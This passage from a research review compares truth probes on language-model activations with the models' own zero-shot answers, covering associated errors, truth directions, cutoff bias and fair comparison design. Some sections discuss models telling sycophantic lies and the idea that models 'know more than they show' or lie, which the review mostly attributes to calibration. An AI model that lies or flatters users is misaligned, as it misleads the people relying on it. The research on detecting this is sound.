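A probe can also fail on ordinary sentences if the model has learned a misleading association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace. If the model has learned nothing about a person, it has no such association, and its answer about their birthplace is a guess.

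The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences based on facts in Wikidata, a public database. To sort the wrong answers, they stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

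They then trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error.

| What the detector uses | Llama: associated errors | Llama: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
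| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

*AUROC for separating correct answers from errors, from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?**

The probes detected guesses well but were much worse at detecting associated errors. This could be a serious problem in practice, because associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, compared with 1% for those with the fewest.

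The researchers used attention to the subject's name both to sort the errors into groups and as one of the detectors, so some of the contrast follows from the sorting. The other detectors are better evidence. The last-token probe read only the final layer, where earlier work often found a weaker truth signal than in the middle layers, so a probe on a middle layer might do somewhat better. But the researchers also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong, and it learned to refuse 82% of new unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones. This suggests that probe placement isn't the whole problem.

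The activations in these results could be tracking either recall or what the model takes to be true. If a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that accurately reads its judgment should also rate that claim as true. The two accounts predict different results only when the model can recognise an answer as wrong but produces it anyway. The probes here also read the activations before the model wrote its answer, whereas most truth probes read a completed statement. One could test this by giving the model its own wrong answers as completed statements and checking whether a truth probe classifies them as false.

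### Evidence for a general truth direction

Several studies find a signal that holds across more varied material. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets and tested them on tasks they hadn't seen. Adding more kinds of data improved the probes much more than adding more examples of the same kind. Training on both affirmative and negated statements had similarly helped probes. A probe may therefore fail on a new task because its training data was too narrow, even if the model has a general truth signal.

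*Probing the Geometry of Truth* finds that probes trained on simple statements also work on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. But not every model has a consistent truth direction, and more capable models tend to have more consistent ones, so a probe's success on one model is only limited evidence about another.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* extends the comparison to definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction, ethics and several kinds of lying. Probes transferred well between most of these but failed on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on sycophantic lies too. The researchers also found directions that were useful for only one kind of truth or a few related ones. They conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, which would explain why one study can find a shared direction while another finds poor transfer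 between two tasks.

The same study found that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, moves the direction for sycophantic lies further from the others. A probe developed on a base model might therefore miss sycophantic lies in a chat assistant.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in method explain some of the disagreements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed when applied unchanged to negated ones. Haller and colleagues found that negation barely hurt performance, but they retrained their probes on the negated statements, so both results can be right.

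But retraining doesn't explain the damage from typing errors and translations. Most of the evidence for a general direction comes from clean English text, so a signal could work across topics and still depend on how a statement is written. Training on many datasets wouldn't necessarily fix this unless some contained errors and unusual wording.

Dies and colleagues define statements about fictional cities as neither true nor false, whereas *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* treats what is true within a story as a kind of truth. Despite this difference, their findings are compatible if fiction works like a separate topic in the model of Bürger and colleagues. Fictional statements would then have their own average activation, far from that of real cities, while "Smallville is located in Kansas" and "Smallville is located in Virginia" could still differ along the general truth direction.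 A probe could therefore rank the two statements correctly even though its threshold would fail on fiction.

Using a different probe might resolve some of the remaining conflicts. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues argue that linear probes at a single layer learn superficial patterns in the wording, which would fit the poor results on reworded text. They propose tracking how the activation changes from layer to layer instead. Making a single-layer probe more flexible is not enough, since the performance of Haller and colleagues' neural probe declined about as much as that of their linear one.

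The effect of model size is still unclear. Haller and colleagues found the steepest decline in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, their largest model, and almost none in Gemma-3 4B, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found more consistent truth directions in more capable models. In the study of graded stability, neither parameter count nor layer count had a consistent effect. Overfitting may explain part of the decline in the 70B model, because its activations contain twice as many numbers as the 8B model's, but its probe had no more statements to learn from. The models' own answers, which involve no trained probe, became slightly more robust with size, which also suggests overfitting. Training the probes on larger sets of altered statements would show whether the decline in the 70B model is real.

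## How do probes compare with the model's own zero-shot answers?

Probes usually beat the model's own answers, but most published comparisons give the probe an advantage. A probe learns from labelled statements, and the labels also set its cutoff between "true" and "false". A zero-shot answer is the model's reply to a direct question with no solved examples in the prompt, so it has neither labelled examples nor a fitted cutoff. The probe's lead also depends on the prompt. A probe trained on bare statements about one topic can do worse on other topics than asking the model directly.

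The size of the probes' lead over zero-shot answers matters in practice because anyone can ask a model a question, while a probe needs access to the activations. Some researchers have also taken the gap as evidence that models know things they don't say, or even that they lie, but the strength of that evidence depends on how sound the comparison is.

### Scoring a zero-shot answer

Suppose a prompt ends with "Is the above statement correct?" Researchers usually don't wait for a written reply. They take the probabilities the model gives to the next token and compute

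s = log p(Yes) − log p(No).

If s is above 0, the answer counts as "Yes". Other words the model might have written next don't count toward the score, so a chat model that would normally begin with "The statement" still gets a score, even if "Yes" and "No" are both very unlikely.

This score is itself a kind of linear probe. In models such as Llama, each word w in the vocabulary has a fixed vector u_w, and the model computes the word's probability from the last layer's rescaled activation h at the final token:

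p(w) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ exp(u_v · h)

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. It is the same for "Yes" and "No", so it cancels when we compare them:

s = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

A zero-shot answer depends on the last layer's activations along one fixed direction, with a cutoff of 0. A probe trained on the same activations can use any direction and cutoff, including these. With enough training data, it should do at least as well on statements like those it was trained on, so a lead on familiar topics is unsurprising. A probe on a middle layer can also use information that no longer lies along any single direction by the last layer.

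Moving the cutoff for s while keeping the direction fixed also shows how much of the probe's lead comes from a bias towards one answer. The rest comes from a better direction or a better layer.

### What a badly placed cutoff costs

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 95 of 100 true statements and to 70 of 100 false ones. It gets 95 true and 30 false statements right, so its accuracy is only 62.5%, even though it answers "Yes" much more often when the statement is true.

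We can estimate how well s separates true from false statements if we assume it follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation for both. If 95% of true statements and 70% of false statements score above 0, their averages are 1.64 and 0.52 standard deviations above 0. The averages are then 1.12 standard deviations apart, and the best cutoff is halfway between them, at 1.08.

| Cutoff for s, in spreads | "Yes" to true statements | "Yes" to false statements | Accuracy |
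|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 51% | 68% |
| 1.08 | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| 1.6 | 52% | 14% | 69% |

The AUROC is Φ(1.12/√2), or about 0.79, in every row, because moving the cutoff doesn't change how the scores rank the statements. A probe with 71% accuracy would score almost nine points higher than this model's answers, even though it would be no better at separating true statements from false ones.

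Burns and colleagues corrected for this bias in 2022, when they compared CCS, their label-free probe, with the models' answers. They counted an answer as positive only if its log-probability exceeded that of the negative answer by a margin γ, chosen so that each answer came up half the time. In the example above, this would move the cutoff to 1.08 and recover the full 71% without any labels. The method works only if the right answers are also split about evenly, which they ensured by balancing their datasets. If 90 of 100 statements were true, the method would reject at least 40 of the true ones.

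| Model | Answers | Answers, balanced | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

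*Accuracy over ten datasets, from Burns and colleagues.*

Moving the cutoff raised the average by 4.4 points, about half the distance from the raw answers to CCS. CCS's remaining lead of 4 points depends heavily on T5, where it led by almost 13 points. Without T5, the average lead would have been under 2 points. On RoBERTa, CCS trailed by 2 points. RoBERTa and DeBERTa don't generate text from left to right as chat models do. Their answers came from versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

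CCS had a clearer advantage in consistency. Burns and colleagues used about nine wordings for each dataset, and the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for the balanced answers. For anyone who can't tell in advance which wording will work, that consistency may matter more than a few points of average accuracy.

T0 was the exception, and Burns and colleagues left it out of their average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Its balanced answers were 13 points more accurate than CCS and exactly as accurate as logistic regression with labels. Training a model on a task can evidently make its answers as accurate as a probe trained with labels.

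When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, CCS stayed about as accurate while UnifiedQA's own answers got worse. But the prefix hardly affected most of the other models, so the result depends on one model that was easy to mislead.

### Why answers and probes disagree

A year later, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) looked at individual disagreements between probe and model instead of averages. It tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models trained only to continue text, on general yes-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowd workers (CREAK). The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer.

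| Dataset | Model | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% |

*Accuracy, from Liu and colleagues.*

The probes' lead over the model's own answers ranged from under one point to more than 20. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this lead to calibration. A well-calibrated method is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets. Its answers were reasonably calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on the other two, the datasets with the probe's smallest and largest leads.

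Better calibration doesn't always improve accuracy. A model that is 99% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time is badly calibrated, but making it less sure wouldn't change any of its answers. Accuracy improves only if the errors mostly favor one answer, so that moving the cutoff corrects some of them. The errors may have been one-sided here, since both models scored exactly 61.8% on BoolQ, as they would if each gave the same answer to nearly every question. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy with a fitted cutoff, so it is unknown how much of the 20-point gap on CREAK a fitted cutoff would remove.

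They divide the cases in which probes do better into three kinds:

- In confabulation, the model's answer is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- In what they call "deception", both are confident, and only the probe is right. They keep the quotation marks because the pattern doesn't show an intention to mislead.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the answers do better on others.

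Confident contradictions between the probe and the model's answer were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. Most of the gap therefore looks more like two imperfect methods making different mistakes than like deception.

If so, combining the two should help. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples. The average beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, and on SciQ it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. The model's answers can add information because the model predicts its answer from the activation at the end of the question, while the probe uses the activation after the candidate answer.

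They also tested answers from a model trained with labels, by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs and comparing its answers with the probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model's answers were better by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe was better by 1.7 on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes far more of the model than a probe does, so this comparison favours the answers. Even so, it suggests that much of a probe's advantage over zero-shot answers comes from labels rather than from access to the activations.

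### Yes/No answers under a correctness question

PRISM, which puts every statement inside a question about its correctness, gives a more direct comparison because the model answers the same question that the probes use. In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B-Chat this question and counted a statement as true if "Yes" was more probable than "No". The model's accuracy averaged 61.7% across the six topics.

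| Method | Final layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, bare statement | 55.7% | 51.7% |
| Neural probe, bare statement | 65.6% | 57.7% |
| Difference of means, with question | 75.2% | 79.2% |
| Neural probe, with question | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| Model's Yes/No answer | 61.7% | |

*Accuracy on topics the probe was not trained on, from Zhang and colleagues.*

On bare statements, only one of the four probes, the more flexible one on the final layer, did better than asking the model, and it led by 4 points. When the prompt included the question, all four probes led by 14 to 18 points.

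The comparison is uneven because Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the cutoff for the Yes/No answers. They did fit a cutoff for two other methods that use the model's output probabilities. One averages the probabilities of the words in the statement, and the other measures how uncertain the model is about them. These methods reached only 56.2% and 58.3%, both lower than the unadjusted Yes/No answers. Asking the model about a statement evidently reveals more than measuring how expected its words are.

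To see how much the missing cutoff could matter, suppose the model answered "Yes" to 98.5% of true statements and 75% of false ones. Its accuracy would be 61.7%, as observed. With the same bell curves as in the example above, the best cutoff would raise it to about 77%, which matches the neural probe on the final layer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model answered "Yes" to each kind of statement, so bias could account for the probe's whole lead over the final-layer answers or for none of it. They conclude that the internal states contain more information about truth than the responses do. That may be right, but supporting it requires the AUROC of the Yes/No scores, which they could have calculated from the probabilities they already had.

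Other results suggest that bias isn't the whole explanation. On science questions, Schouten and colleagues' probes outscored Llama2-7b's next-word answers by 9 to 16 points, even though the scoring method should cancel a constant preference for one answer. But the researchers chose the most accurate layer for each probe, which favors the probes over the model's output.

### Adding a third answer

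A yes-or-no question forces the model to choose even when it has no information. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore compare probes with the models' answers on statements that are true, false or neither. Their "neither" statements use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

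The zero-shot prompt listed six numbered options. The probability of "1" counted towards true, that of "2" towards false, and the combined probability of "3" and "4" towards neither. The last two options were meant to catch models that weren't following the instructions. One of them called the statement true, false and neither at once. If most of the probability fell outside the first four numbers, the model counted as abstaining.

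Their probe, sAwMIL, combines three linear classifiers, one each for true, false and neither. Each separates its class from the other two, and a last step turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. Unlike most probes, sAwMIL learns separate directions for "true" and "false" instead of assuming they are opposites. The directions it found weren't exact opposites, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that a single axis from false to true is too simple.

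The score for each method is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. The probe's scores below include statements on which it would normally abstain.

| Statements | Answers, base models | Answers, chat models | Probe, same dataset | Probe, trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.82 or 0.90 |
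| Medicines | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.62 or 0.72 |

*Average Matthews correlation, calculated from the results of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. The last column depends on which dataset the probe was trained on.*

The probe outperforms the model's zero-shot answers even on datasets it wasn't trained on, which is good evidence that it didn't just learn the quirks of one dataset. Some of this lead may come from choosing the best layer for each model after seeing the test results, which would inflate any probe's results.

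The probe also has an advantage because it learns from hundreds of labelled examples that made-up names count as "neither". A person asked whether Staakess is in Marbate might reasonably say no, because neither place exists, but a model that gives this answer is marked wrong. On the cities data, a model that judged every real statement correctly but called every invented one false would get a coefficient of only 0.68. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models tend to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, said "false" too often, but it still scored 0.82 on cities, the best of the 16 models, so it must have recognised some of the invented names. A chat model's score of 0.55 may therefore considerably understate what it knows about real cities.

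The format also lowered some models' zero-shot scores. Mistral-7B scored 0.00 on cities before instruction training and 0.44 after it, while the probe scored 0.99 on both versions. The base model probably knew as much about geography but was worse at picking a number from a list. Small changes to the instructions, such as replacing "correct" with "true" or shuffling the option numbers, could change the scores noticeably, especially for the Qwen models. Adding solved examples to the prompt would probably have helped most where the format was the problem.

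Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also adapted three ordinary true/false probes by letting them abstain when unsure, and counted an abstention as "neither". In some settings, these probes did worse than the zero-shot answers. They often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, and their performance fell sharply when they had to read every token in the sentence instead of only the last one. Asking the model directly avoids having to choose which token to read, which is a practical advantage when the claims appear within ordinary text.

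### A 2026 comparison with fifty labelled questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used far fewer labels. They took five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one:

d_i = h(Q_i, right) − average of h(Q_i, wrong)

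Here h is the activation at the final token, rescaled to length 1. The average of these differences gives a direction, and the predicted answer is the one whose activation lies furthest along it. The best layer was usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The subtraction was essential. When Armstrong and colleagues compared right answers with a blank space instead of with wrong answers, they found a very consistent direction, but using it to choose answers was less accurate than using the model's own probabilities. The direction mostly detected whether the prompt contained an answer.

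| Model | Answer likelihood, ARC | Direction, ARC | Gain on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 45% | 43 points |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41% | 61% | 42 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44% | 67% | 38 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 80% | 42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 59% | 52 points |

*Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, and the direction's lead on TruthfulQA, from Armstrong and colleagues.*

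These are among the largest leads in the literature, but the baseline differs from the zero-shot answers discussed so far. Armstrong and colleagues measured how probable each answer's wording was after the question, averaged over its tokens, rather than asking the models which answer was correct. This favours familiar phrases, which on TruthfulQA are often myths. A chat model asked to pick from all the options could compare them directly, and would probably do much better than 46% on school science. Without that baseline, the results show that the direction is more accurate than likelihood, but not whether it is more accurate than asking the model.

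The gain on TruthfulQA also depended on training with TruthfulQA questions. For the three smallest models, a direction learned from ARC improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most natural continuation of a text, the ARC direction did 11 to 27 points worse than likelihood. In most models, the directions for different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular. Armstrong and colleagues relate this to *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, an earlier study by Orgad, Toker and colleagues in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on tasks that required different skills.

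A separate test is closer to how most truth probes work. Qwen-2.5-1.5B read one question-and-answer pair at a time, and the direction had to tell right answers from wrong ones across 500 questions. The direction's AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for likelihood. A fitted cutoff can't explain this lead, because AUROC doesn't use one. But likelihood is also at a disadvantage here, because an answer that contains a rare word gets a low probability even when it is right, so comparing likelihoods across different questions makes little sense. The probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct would be easier to compare.

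The direction did not improve accuracy when the model wrote its own answers. For questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model wrote five answers and the direction chose one. Its choices were 35.3% accurate, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most probable reply, although a perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues blame the format, since the training answers were short phrases and the generated ones were often full sentences. That explanation is plausible but untested. The poor result seriously limits the direction's use for checking a chatbot's replies.

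In the study, a logistic regression trained on the same 50 questions came within about 2 points of the simple average, and doubling the number of questions didn't help. A probe therefore needs only a modest number of labels to do well on a narrow task. Fifty short questions also fit easily into a prompt, so there is little reason to compare such a probe only with zero-shot answers.

### What a fair comparison needs

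The model and the probe should receive the same prompt. Otherwise the comparison may measure the effect of the correctness question, as it would if PRISM's prompted probes were compared with answers to a different question. Using several wordings is better than using one, because a single wording can happen to lower the accuracy of the model's answers without affecting the probe much. Honesty instructions probably matter less, since they made little consistent difference to the answers of the models Long and colleagues tested.

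Both methods also need a cutoff fitted on the same labelled statements. For the answers, this cutoff is the value of s above which an answer counts as "Yes". Reporting the answers' accuracy before and after this step, along with the AUROC, helps separate bias from a difference in how well the two methods rank statements. If the fitted answers match the probe, the model's output already contained the information the probe found.

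The test statements should come from topics not used to train the probe or set the cutoff, since both may work better on some topics than on others and would be applied to new topics in practice.

A few-shot baseline, in which the prompt includes solved examples, would give the model's answers some of the benefit that probes get from labels. The examples show a base model what format to use and can correct a bias toward "Yes". They should come from the probe's training topics, include equal numbers of true and false statements, and appear in several orders, since a model may be biased toward the last label in the prompt. Haller and colleagues used a few-shot baseline and found that unusual wording harmed the answers more than the probes. This is some of the better evidence that probes have a real advantage, since a fixed cutoff can't explain the result.

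A small lead could also be due to chance. Both methods judge the same statements, so only the statements they disagree on affect the lead. Suppose that out of 1,000 statements, only the probe is right on 60 and only the model's answer is right on 40. The probe leads by 2 percentage points, but 100 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. Several of the leads in the older studies are 2 points or less.

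No study discussed here meets all of these conditions. The chat models that Long and colleagues tested already judged nearly all simple affirmative statements correctly, so a probe can add little there. Comparing the two methods on claims that current models often get wrong would be more informative, but the conditions are hardest to meet for those claims, and researchers would need reliable labels for them.
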